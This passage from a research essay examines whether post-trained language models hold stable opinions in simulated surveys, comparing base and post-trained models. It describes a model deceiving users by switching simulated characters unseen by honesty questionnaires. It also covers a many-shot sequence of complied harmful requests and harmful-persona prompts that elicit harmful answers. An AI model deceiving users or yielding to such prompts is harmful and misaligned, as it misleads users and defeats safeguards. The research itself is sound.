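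Even when a model answers as a single speaker, the form of the question still influences its answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then corrected itself, apparently because it has a strong tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues interpret this as a flawed portrayal of the assistant. If a model had a similar tendency on survey questions, the resulting answers would look like opinions.

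### Does anything besides the character have aims?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a post-trained model's behaviour the assistant persona explains. They describe several views of what else might influence that behaviour, and under each, a survey of the assistant could miss something different.

| Picture | What has aims | What a survey of the assistant could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, with the network as a neutral simulation engine | Little, apart from flaws in the simulation |
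| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses which of them speaks | A change of speaker between questions |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the assistant | The actor's own views, if they distort the part |
| Narrative | Nobody in particular, but the story has a direction | What becomes of the assistant later in the story |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a mask) | The network itself, for reasons foreign to people | Aims that the assistant's replies conceal |

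The router is the least familiar of these, and Marks and colleagues give an example. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies, so a questionnaire about honesty would not detect a problem in either of them.

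The main argument for the operating-system picture is that pretraining has already produced a flexible way to simulate agents with goals, and training tends to reuse what a network can already do. But training can also create goal-directed behaviour from nothing, since networks that start from random parameters have learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training would give more opportunity for this. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and by the end of that year they had not found their account less useful, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

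### Helpful people in the base model

If post-training selects a character, something like that character should already exist in the base model. *The Assistant Axis* tests this using internal activity, the long list of numbers a network computes at each token. The team first had three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a jester. Each model answered 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. The team discarded the responses in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the internal activity over the rest.

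The roles differed most along one dimension, which was nearly the same in all three models. Bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other. The assistant's default activity was about 3% of the range from the consultants' end. The team then defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activity minus the average activity over the fully played roles.

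To find out what this direction meant before post-training, the team computed it in post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the internal activity of the two base models. These then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. When the models were pushed towards the assistant, the speakers in their completions more often had supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and more often called themselves friendly or helpful. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell significantly. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

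The team concludes that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful, harmless human types in the base model and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The steering experiment shows that the direction was already meaningful in the base models. It is weaker evidence that post-training built the assistant from these types, because it compares base models with post-trained ones without examining the steps in between.

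If the conclusion is right, an assistant's survey answers may partly reflect the opinions that consultants, therapists and coaches express in pretraining text. Those people are a small and probably unrepresentative part of any reference population. But the experiment didn't include questions about political opinions, and the people who rate answers in post-training could easily have more influence on the assistant's survey answers.

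### Writing the user's words

A researcher who wants ordinary people's views from a post-trained model might try to bypass the assistant by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. Developers normally train only on the assistant's replies, so a post-trained model might predict users as neutrally as a base model does. Marks and colleagues tested this with a user message saying that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, for example a dice problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip.

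A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads, which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time and with tails 1% of the time. Across 50 variants that changed the tasks and swapped heads with tails, it still favoured the tasks the assistant prefers, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on base and post-trained versions of the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each of ten harmless tasks was paired with each of ten harmful ones, giving 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, so that any bias toward the word "heads" or toward the first task would cancel out. The measure was the average probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one. A fair coin would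 give 0.

The base models' bias stayed near zero, except for a mild bias in the largest Qwen model. Most post-trained models favoured the harmless task, and the bias was generally larger in larger models. Nguyen also asked six of them directly, as assistants, which task in each pair they would rather do. The last column below gives the correlation, over the 100 pairs, between the strength of that stated preference and the bias in the coin.

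| Post-trained model | Bias | Probability of the harmless result | Correlation with the stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.078 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.235 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.662 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.584 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.257 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.577 | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Nguyen could see when the bias arises in the Olmo models because their developers released a copy from each stage of training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model and hardly changed after training on example dialogues, then rose to 0.40 after training on pairs of better and worse chat replies. A parallel version, whose pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead, did not develop the bias. The bias therefore seems to come from judgements about how an assistant should behave.

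Changing the assistant's character also changed the coin's bias. Nguyen tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to give reckless advice about extreme sports or money. The user requests in that training were ordinary and benign, yet the bias reversed, to −0.14 and −0.17. In the larger Qwen models, the same kind of training reduced the bias without reversing it.

Nguyen gives two possible readings. The assistant's traits may affect the network's predictions of other speakers while the underlying predictor remains neutral. Or post-training may have given the whole network a preference, leaving no neutral predictor separate from the character. The experiments fit both readings, so Nguyen suggests training models to have other distinct characters and checking whether the coin follows each character's preferences.

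The harmful tasks in this test included nerve agents and terrorism, and assistants have unusually strong preferences about these. An assistant's view on the minimum wage may not carry over to simulated users in the same way. The result is still a reason not to treat a post-trained model's simulated users as a sample of the public, because post-training can change what they say even when the assistant isn't speaking.

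### An assistant's portrayal of a Republican

Most simulated surveys take a more direct route and ask the assistant to answer as someone else. A base model that continues a text by a Republican draws on what Republicans have written, along with what others have written about them. A post-trained model may add another layer, in which the speaker is the assistant and the Republican is a part it plays. This is simulation at second hand. If $\lambda$ is the weight on an assistant playing a Republican, and the rest of the weight is on Republicans themselves, then

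$$p(y \mid c) = (1-\lambda)\,p(y \mid \text{Republican}) + \lambda\,p(y \mid \text{assistant as Republican})$$

Suppose 45% of Republicans support some policy. An assistant that answers as a typical Republican may oppose it in 95% of its replies. With $\lambda = 0.8$, simulated support is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. This error can occur even if the assistant has accurate information about Republicans' views. If 55% of them are opposed and the assistant gives the more common answer every time, none of its replies would support the policy.

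There is some evidence for this extra layer. The Assistant Axis had to distinguish responses that fully took on a role from those that showed some of its traits while still claiming to be an AI. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed in China. When its internal activity was pushed away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

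The assistant may also influence a character who never mentions being an AI. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned books and scripts into simulated worlds and had language models play the characters from a chosen point in the story. At every decision, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona. In about three-quarters of decisions, the model's default action was already one the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character would have been. If the same happens in surveys, a simulated radical would be recognisable as a radical but would express milder views than a real one.

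That prediction conflicts with Bang and colleagues' finding that post-trained models exaggerate party differences. But both could occur if an assistant overstates how closely people follow their party while avoiding positions it treats as objectionable. The direction of the error would then depend on the question, so applying the same correction to every question wouldn't remove it.

The persona does affect what the model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a simple classifier that used only words and fragments of words to guess which of 43 personas had produced a text. It was right 32.6% of the time, 14 times the rate of chance, so the personas didn't all sound the same. But a classifier can recognise a nurse by words such as "ward" and "shift", so the result doesn't establish that the personas expressed the right opinions.

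Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe on the default assistant, and its scores for harmful and benign tasks reversed when the model played an evil character. They should not have reversed if the assistant had still disapproved of the harmful tasks while playing the role. In Gemma-3-27B, the gap between the two scores went from −4.52 to +1.15. With a comparison probe that used a separate model's representation of the same text, the gap went only from −3.23 to −1.01. This suggests that the reversal came from how the network evaluated the tasks, and not merely from the words in the conversation.

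Strengthening the same direction also appeared to make the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on seven characters and applied each probe to the other six. Every probe predicted the other characters' preferences better than expected from the similarity between the two characters' choices, but remained somewhat biased towards the character it was trained on.

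Playing a character in Gemma seems to replace much of the assistant's preference structure. The replacement may be incomplete, since the evil character's preference for harm registered much more weakly than the assistant's preference against it. Evil is also a vivid and familiar role, and a less vivid one, such as "a Republican from Ohio with moderate views on trade", could leave more of the assistant's preferences in place.

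One could measure how much the assistant contributes to a simulated Republican's answers by asking the same questions while gradually pushing the network away from the assistant end of the axis. If the answers stay the same, the assistant was contributing little. The push would have to be small, because a strong one makes Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

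A critic could accept all this and deny that the assistant differs in kind from the authors behind a base model's answer. Marks and colleagues themselves say that post-training results in a distribution over assistants and not in a single, coherent one. The conversation goes on changing the weights. For instance, a long series of examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests can make it comply with another, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies. *R$^2$A* (2026) builds the same idea into a formula for a post-trained model's output:

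$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\,P(\tau \mid x, z)\,dz$$

Here $\tau$ is the output, $x$ is the task and conversation, $p$ is a description of the desired persona, and $z$ is the persona state that becomes active. This is the mixture formula with persona states in place of authors.

The critic is right about the form of the account, but the same formula would fit a person with unshakeable opinions, with all the weight on one $z$. The form therefore tells us very little. The important question is how far the weights move when the context changes.

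In the minimum-wage example, a remark about a union meeting raised the base model's probability of a yes from 0.48 to 0.71. Suppose that post-training gives 98% of the weight to an assistant who says yes with probability 0.7, and L and R authors share the rest in their old proportions. If the assistant is as likely to make the remark as an R author is, the remark now raises the probability only from 0.696 to 0.700. The two models differ only in degree, but the same sentence that would change the base model's survey answer would hardly affect the post-trained model's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of these findings, similarly treats the assistant as a privileged persona rather than one passing role among many.

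*The Assistant Axis* reports mixed results on how concentrated the weights are in real models. The team ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with other language models playing the users. The three post-trained models stayed in the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona had a stronger effect, drawing harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions on their own. The team concludes that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant.

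### What a stable respondent would need

The assistant would count as a respondent with stable views only if it gave the same answer when the wording changed, kept that answer through unrelated conversation, returned to it after playing another character, and acted on it when it had a choice to make. These requirements apply only to the assistant character, so the network could still express different values in other roles.

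The evidence is strongest for the preference against seriously harmful tasks. In Nguyen's direct questions, the six models chose the harmless task in all 1,200 cases, whichever task came first. The strength of the preference also helped predict a different kind of behaviour in the coin flips. Even this preference does not hold under the persona prompts just described, so it is stable only in a limited range of contexts.

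There is less evidence that the post-trained character holds stable opinions on contested topics. In Moore and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Llama 3 was perfectly consistent on some controversial topics and quite inconsistent on others. Kovač and colleagues found that an unrelated chat about chess or grammar could shift ChatGPT's answers to questions about values. The Assistant Axis measures how assistant-like a reply is, but two equally assistant-like replies could take opposite sides on the minimum wage. A stable character may also have no view on a subject. If it sets out both sides every time someone asks, its behaviour is stable, but a pollster has no opinion to record.

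Researchers can partly stabilise the assistant character. When the team kept the activity of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from falling below the assistant's typical level on the axis, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional understanding. Researchers could use the same method to study opinions by giving the assistant a political questionnaire after coding help, after a therapy-like conversation and after role-play, with and without the limit on drift. If the answers varied less with the limit, drift away from the assistant would explain part of their instability, but if they varied just as much, the assistant itself would lack a settled view.

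## What does a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version measure?

Researchers often put the same survey to a base model and its post-trained version and read the difference as a change in the model's values. The shift towards liberal and educated groups in OpinionQA invites that reading. But the answers can change a great deal even if no author changes an opinion. In the minimum-wage example, the base model gave L authors a weight of 0.4 and R authors 0.6, and said yes with probability 0.48. Suppose post-training changes the weights to 0.95 and 0.05. The probability of a yes is then

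$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.865$$

Neither type of author has changed its answers, so the shift of 38 percentage points comes from a change in which type of author answers. It would be a mistake to report it as a change in the model's values.

### New weights or new answers

Demographers have long had the same problem. A town's death rate can rise because people of every age die more often, or because the population has grown older. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference into two parts. Economists use a regression method for the same purpose, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two overlap only in special circumstances. Kitagawa's simpler version is enough for authors who fall into types. If $w_a$ is the weight of author type $a$ in the base model and $p_a$ its probability of a yes, and primes mark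 the same quantities after post-training, then

$$\sum_a w'_a p'_a - \sum_a w_a p_a = \sum_a (w'_a - w_a)\,p_a + \sum_a w'_a\,(p'_a - p_a)$$

The first sum on the right is the composition part, the change we would see if every type kept its old answers and only the weights moved. The second is the response part, which comes from types that answer differently than before. In the example the composition part is 0.385 and the response part is zero. Other changes lead to the same 0.865:

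| What changes | Weights of L and R | L says yes | R says yes | Composition part | Response part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.385 | 0 |
| Only the answers | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.795 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Both | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| One new respondent replaces both types | 0, 0 | – | – | undefined | undefined |

The third row is what one common kind of post-training might produce. Developers reward the model for approved replies and penalise it for moving far from its original distribution. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this is equivalent to a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The ideal result is

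$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi$ is the original model, $r$ the reward for reply $y$ to request $x$, and $\beta$ a number that grows as the penalty weakens. If raters like the way L authors write and don't care what they conclude, the update raises L's weight and leaves each type's answers alone, as in the first row. If raters reward a yes from anybody, the odds of a yes rise for both types. L's weight rises too, because a yes is more likely to have come from an L author. Multiplying the odds of a yes by 6.9 gives the figures in the third row.

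Even if all these weights and probabilities were known, the split would depend on a choice of convention. The formula above measures the effect of the change in weights using the old answers. Using the new answers is equally valid, and in the third row it gives a composition part of 0.091 and a response part of 0.294. The new weights then account for 24% of the change, compared with 47% under the formula above.

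The formula does not work in the fourth row because it requires the same list of types on both sides, and a respondent whom the base model never represented has no earlier answer to compare with.

### What it would take to separate them

A survey that records one answer per speaker gives only the totals, 0.48 and 0.865, which fit every row of the table. Several answers from each speaker contain more information, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, work out when that information is enough to recover the hidden types. The answers have to be independent within a type, and the researcher has to know the number of types in advance. With two types and three yes-or-no questions, there are seven unknowns (one weight and six probabilities of a yes) and seven independent frequencies, which is generally enough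 to recover the types.

Having more independent frequencies than unknowns doesn't guarantee that the frequencies determine each type's weight and answers. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three types and four yes-or-no questions in which infinitely many combinations of weights and answers produce the same frequencies, even though there are 15 independent frequencies and only 14 unknowns. For a base model, nobody knows even roughly how many types there should be.

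The mathematics also recovers the types without labels, since swapping the labels doesn't change the data. This doesn't matter when describing one population, but a before-and-after comparison has to match the types in one model with those in the other. Suppose the base model has types that say yes with probability 0.9 and 0.2, and the post-trained model has types that say yes with probability 0.97 and 0.795. The 0.795 type may be R after persuasion, or it may be a different type. We would need further evidence, such as vocabulary or answers on unrelated subjects, to distinguish these cases.

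It is also harder to tell whether a post-trained model answers as a single respondent. A mix of the two types with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 would answer yes to both of two similar questions with probability 0.772, while a single respondent who says yes 86.5% of the time would do so with probability 0.748. A researcher would need about 1,400 pairs of answers to separate those figures by two standard errors, compared with about 50 pairs for the base model's weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

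Another test is to condition both models on text by an R author. If post-training changed only the weight given to each kind of author, enough of this text should bring the probability of a yes back down to 0.2 in both models. The post-trained model would need more text, because it starts with less weight on R. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a related experiment with explicit instructions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions about everyday decisions. They then measured which side each model took by default and whether it could take the other side when told to.

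When the training simply supplied the right answers, the models soon took the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, instructions to take the other side worked less and less well. The models also got worse at identifying which of two answers expressed the other side, even though this doesn't require agreeing with it. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama on this identification task alone. Its success at both the task and following instructions to take the other side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it still mostly took the trained side by default.

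Changing the weights alone would not make a model unable to recognise a collectivist answer, so this training evidently changed something else too. However, the training was far more one-sided than ordinary post-training, and Dierking and colleagues don't present it as representative of deployed models. At least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant. The experiment shows that a response part can arise, but it doesn't measure how large that part is in a typical pair of base and post-trained models.

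### Answering as people and predicting how people answer

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues published a comparison that separates two tasks earlier studies had often treated as one. In emulation, a model writes many individual answers, and the researcher combines them into a population distribution. In estimation, the researcher asks the model to state directly how the population would answer. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, just as a person with strong opinions may still know what the latest polls found.

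They tested the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on the 59 Pew questions about economic matters. For each question, they tried to match seven populations: the general public, Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and upper-income people.

For emulation, both versions answered each question 100 times in free text. To make a base model answer as a Democrat, Grief-Albert and colleagues added an earlier exchange to the interview transcript, where the participant says "I am a Democrat." They instead instructed the post-trained models to simulate a participant with that attribute.

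To estimate a distribution, a base model completed a text that introduced the estimate and stopped just before the first percentage, and the researchers averaged several completions. The post-trained models gave percentages on request. They always chose the most probable token, so one reply was enough. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers across the seven populations. The uniform baseline scores 0.582.

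| Models | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models emulated every population better than their post-trained versions did in every pair, on both total variation and Wasserstein distance. They beat a uniform baseline, which gives each option equal probability, in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. The base models evidently put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale more often than on the right option.

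At estimation, the post-trained models were better in two of the three pairs. In the third, Olmo 3 7B, the two versions nearly tied on Wasserstein distance, and the base model was slightly ahead on total variation (0.278 against 0.285). The near tie is an average of opposite results for different groups. The post-trained version was much closer to the general public (0.351 against 0.529) and much further from the very conservative (0.760 against 0.582). Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the best score of any model, 0.267.

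A finding that post-training moved a model closer to the public, or further from it, means little until we know which task the model performed. Post-trained Olmo 32B was 0.347 from the human answers when it estimated them and 0.643 when it answered as individual people. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this difference between describing a population and reproducing it a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Base Olmo 7B showed the reverse pattern, with its simulated people much closer to the real ones (0.415) than its stated percentages were (0.605).

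Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured how far apart the six groups were, using the total variation distance between every two groups, for people and for each model. The distances were about 70% of their human size in the base models and roughly double it in the post-trained models. The base models also matched the human ranking of which groups differ most more closely, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 against 0.35 to 0.59. But in the largest pair of models the two correlations were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59), and 15 distances among six overlapping groups are too few to draw much from a small difference.

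The main weakness is that the two versions received different prompts. The researchers instructed the post-trained models to give the response that a person with some attribute would give, which could easily draw out the typical answer every time. The base models' transcripts contained no such instruction. The researchers also sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more probable, to get more varied replies. This did not help much, since post-trained replies to the same question were still 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as base replies, measured by shared two-word phrases.

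The language model that judged the free-text replies is another source of error. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.66, rising to 0.72 on replies that both marked as usable. Random errors probably don't explain the base models' advantage, because they would spread out the post-trained models' concentrated answers and bring them closer to the public's. Systematic errors on one style of writing could still distort the comparison. The results also come from a single survey on one subject, with open models of at most 32 billion parameters.

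### Lower entropy as a simpler explanation

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the post-trained models may be simulating at second hand, with an assistant playing each Democrat or Republican. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training lowers the entropy of a model's output without involving any character. The simpler explanation does surprisingly well on the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, and post-training makes every answer sharper by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them:

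$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.69 \qquad \frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} = 0.31$$

The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 38 without any stereotyping. The base models' result also has a simple explanation. If a model ignores the group label three times in ten and then answers yes half the time, the groups' shares of yes answers become 57% and 43%, and the gap shrinks to 70% of its true size.

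Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, provide broader evidence on entropy from 20 datasets and 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Their score compares a model's error with that of the uniform baseline:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform baseline, so a uniform guess scores 0 and a perfect match 100. For stability, Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over the dataset. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and became a loss once the normalised entropy of the human answers passed about 0.8. Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training lowered the score by 1.74 points by making answers less spread out and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably through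 better instruction-following.

Those 6.46 points may come partly from a difference in task. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, but had the post-trained models state percentages. They checked that stated percentages work better than letter probabilities for post-trained models, which is a good reason to use them when comparing each model's best performance. But in the terms used above, the base models were closer to emulating, while the post-trained models were estimating.

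Comparing which option each model favours is a way to test how much of the difference between them entropy explains. Sharpening a distribution makes its most popular option more popular but never changes which option that is, so if the post-trained model favours a different option from the base model, sharpening can't be the only cause. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports figures that allow a rough version of this test. Base Llama 70B leaned towards yes on 860 of 1,222 items and its post-trained version on 651, so at least 209 items changed sides. Sharpening can't explain those changes, but a reduced bias towards yes could.

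An average can hide a large change. In the same figures, the mean probability of a yes fell only slightly, from 55.2% in the base model to 50.4% in the post-trained model, but the standard deviation rose from 9.0 to 41.0 percentage points. The base model gave a probability fairly close to 50% on nearly every question, while the post-trained model often gave one close to 0% or 100%.

### Five designs and what each can answer

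No single design makes a base model and an assistant equal in every respect, so the choice depends on the question.

| Design | Question it can answer | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Give both models the same bare prompt | How do the two systems continue this text? | Who is likely to be speaking, and how familiar the format is |
| Give the base model a dialogue with an assistant | How much of the difference appears once an assistant is speaking? | Which assistant the dialogue implies, and how much weight it gets |
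| Describe the same person to both | Does the same description lead to the same answers? | Whether the person speaks directly or an assistant plays the part |
| Ask both to estimate the same population | What can each model report about other people's opinions? | Skill at following the request and giving usable percentages |
| Use one stated set of contexts for both | How do the systems differ across these inputs, on average and in spread? | How well the contexts suit each model, and whose purposes their weights reflect |

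Giving a base model and its post-trained version the same bare prompt makes the comparison equal only in form. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, the base version of OLMo answered no to all 1,222 items, while its post-trained version answered yes to 66. Because the base model gave the same answer to every item, its answers reveal nothing about its politics, and the difference is not evidence that post-training made OLMo slightly more agreeable about politics.

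The second design asks how far one can get by choosing the speaker without training. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt by Askell and colleagues (2021) that consists of 14 conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. Take again an assistant who says yes to the minimum-wage question with probability 0.7 and has 98% of the weight after post-training, which gives 0.696 in total. Suppose the 14 conversations give a similar assistant 80% of the weight in the base model. The base model then says yes with probability

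$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.48 = 0.656$$

The bare comparison showed a difference of 0.216, and about four fifths of it disappears when both models have an assistant speaking. In a real experiment, the remaining fifth could arise because the base model still gives some weight to other authors, or because the two assistants have different opinions. The conversations used to introduce the assistant could also affect the result. If the assistant in them is keen on labour history, for example, the base model may infer political views as well as helpfulness. A careful study would use several sets of non-political conversations and measure how much the result changes between them.

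Describing the same person to both models comes closest to isolating the response part, because the description is meant to hold the author fixed. Grief-Albert and colleagues' six groups are an example, though "a Democrat" could be many different people. A difference between the models' answers could mean that they simulate different Democrats, that the post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Democrat, or that post-training has weakened the description's influence on the answers, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. Longer descriptions would reduce the first problem. To help with the third, researchers could ask each model which of several answers the person would give, and separately ask it to speak as that person.

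An advantage of asking a model to estimate public opinion is that its own values, if it has any, should not affect the answer. An assistant that favours a higher minimum wage and one that opposes it can both report that 55% of the public is in favour. Better estimates after post-training therefore don't show that a model has become more like the public. They may not even show that it has learned more about the public, since Grief-Albert and colleagues' base models already matched or beat the uniform baseline in most of their estimates. Post-training could just have made that knowledge easier to elicit.

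In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put the same 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during post-training, starting from the base model. Each model wrote five replies per question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each reply was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The paper defines a model's values on a topic as the averages of these estimates over the topic's 50 questions.

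In Bhatia and colleagues' first experiments, most of the change came early, and it depended on the training data. On immigration, Llama 3 3B's neutrality rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI assistant. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, its neutrality barely changed (0.01) and its support rose by 0.15. They think WildChat made the model more neutral because the assistant in those conversations tended to avoid taking sides.

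Their definition is precise, and anyone can repeat the measurement. But it counts every shift in the answers as a shift in values, even one that comes entirely from a change of speaker. Training on WildChat may have led Llama to answer as an assistant that doesn't discuss its politics, without changing what the model would write in a union newsletter. The 550 questions can't be used to check this, because they all come from what people asked chatbots. The researchers also had to add "Response:" after each question for the base models, so the two versions did not get exactly the same text.

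### The case for a plain comparison

One could reply that none of this matters, because we can compare two systems on the same input whatever they are, just as we can check whether a thermostat or a weather forecast is closer to tomorrow's temperature. If a company replaces a base model with its post-trained version and the replies about immigration change, users will see the new replies regardless of whether the weights or the authors' views changed.

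Comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version are still worth publishing because they measure how post-training changes the answers, which doesn't require a theory of whose view the base model expresses. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests political stances, found that the share of neutral answers rose after instruction tuning from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. People who want a straight answer would notice that change, as would people who worry about chatbots influencing voters.

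Even a plain comparison requires choices about what counts as behaviour. In the same study, Qwen's stances became less consistent after instruction tuning (from 56.5% to 54.2%) when neutral and unsure answers were counted, but more consistent (from 63.0% to 70.3%) when those answers were left out of the same set of replies.

A matched pair can also support a claim about causes. The post-trained model started as the base model, so if the two respond differently to identical input, the training in between caused the difference. Identifying which part of the training caused it requires varying the parts separately. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using three base models and OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. They made training sets in which one group's share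 of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and trained the models on them with several methods.

When the models answered without reasoning first, their answers to questions covered in training were more lopsided than the training data, whichever method the researchers used. The size of the exaggeration depended more on the method than on the model or the pair of groups. So a post-trained model may lean much further to one side than its training data did. Comparing it with its base model measures the combined effect of the opinions in that data and the training method.

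None of this is enough to conclude that the model changed its values. A person changes her values when she used to hold one view and now holds another, so this claim requires someone who was there before and after, while the behavioural claim requires only two systems and an input. In the first row of the table at the start, nobody has changed their views, because L and R authors think what they always thought. Similarly, a newspaper that replaces its conservative columnist with a liberal one changes what it prints without either columnist changing their mind. The claim would have some merit in the second row, where the same authors now answer differently. In the fourth row, a new respondent has views that no earlier respondent gave up.

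The distinction matters when somebody adds context. If post-training changed only the weights, a few paragraphs by an R author will bring back R's answers, which will surprise anyone relying on the 0.865. If it changed the answers themselves, the same paragraphs will have much less effect. Liu and colleagues found a difference of this sort between models whose final answers all leaned Republican. Some had leaned that way since the first stage of training, while others had been neutral until a later stage. One intervention, applied while the models were answering, changed 2% of the first group's answers and 10% of the second group's.
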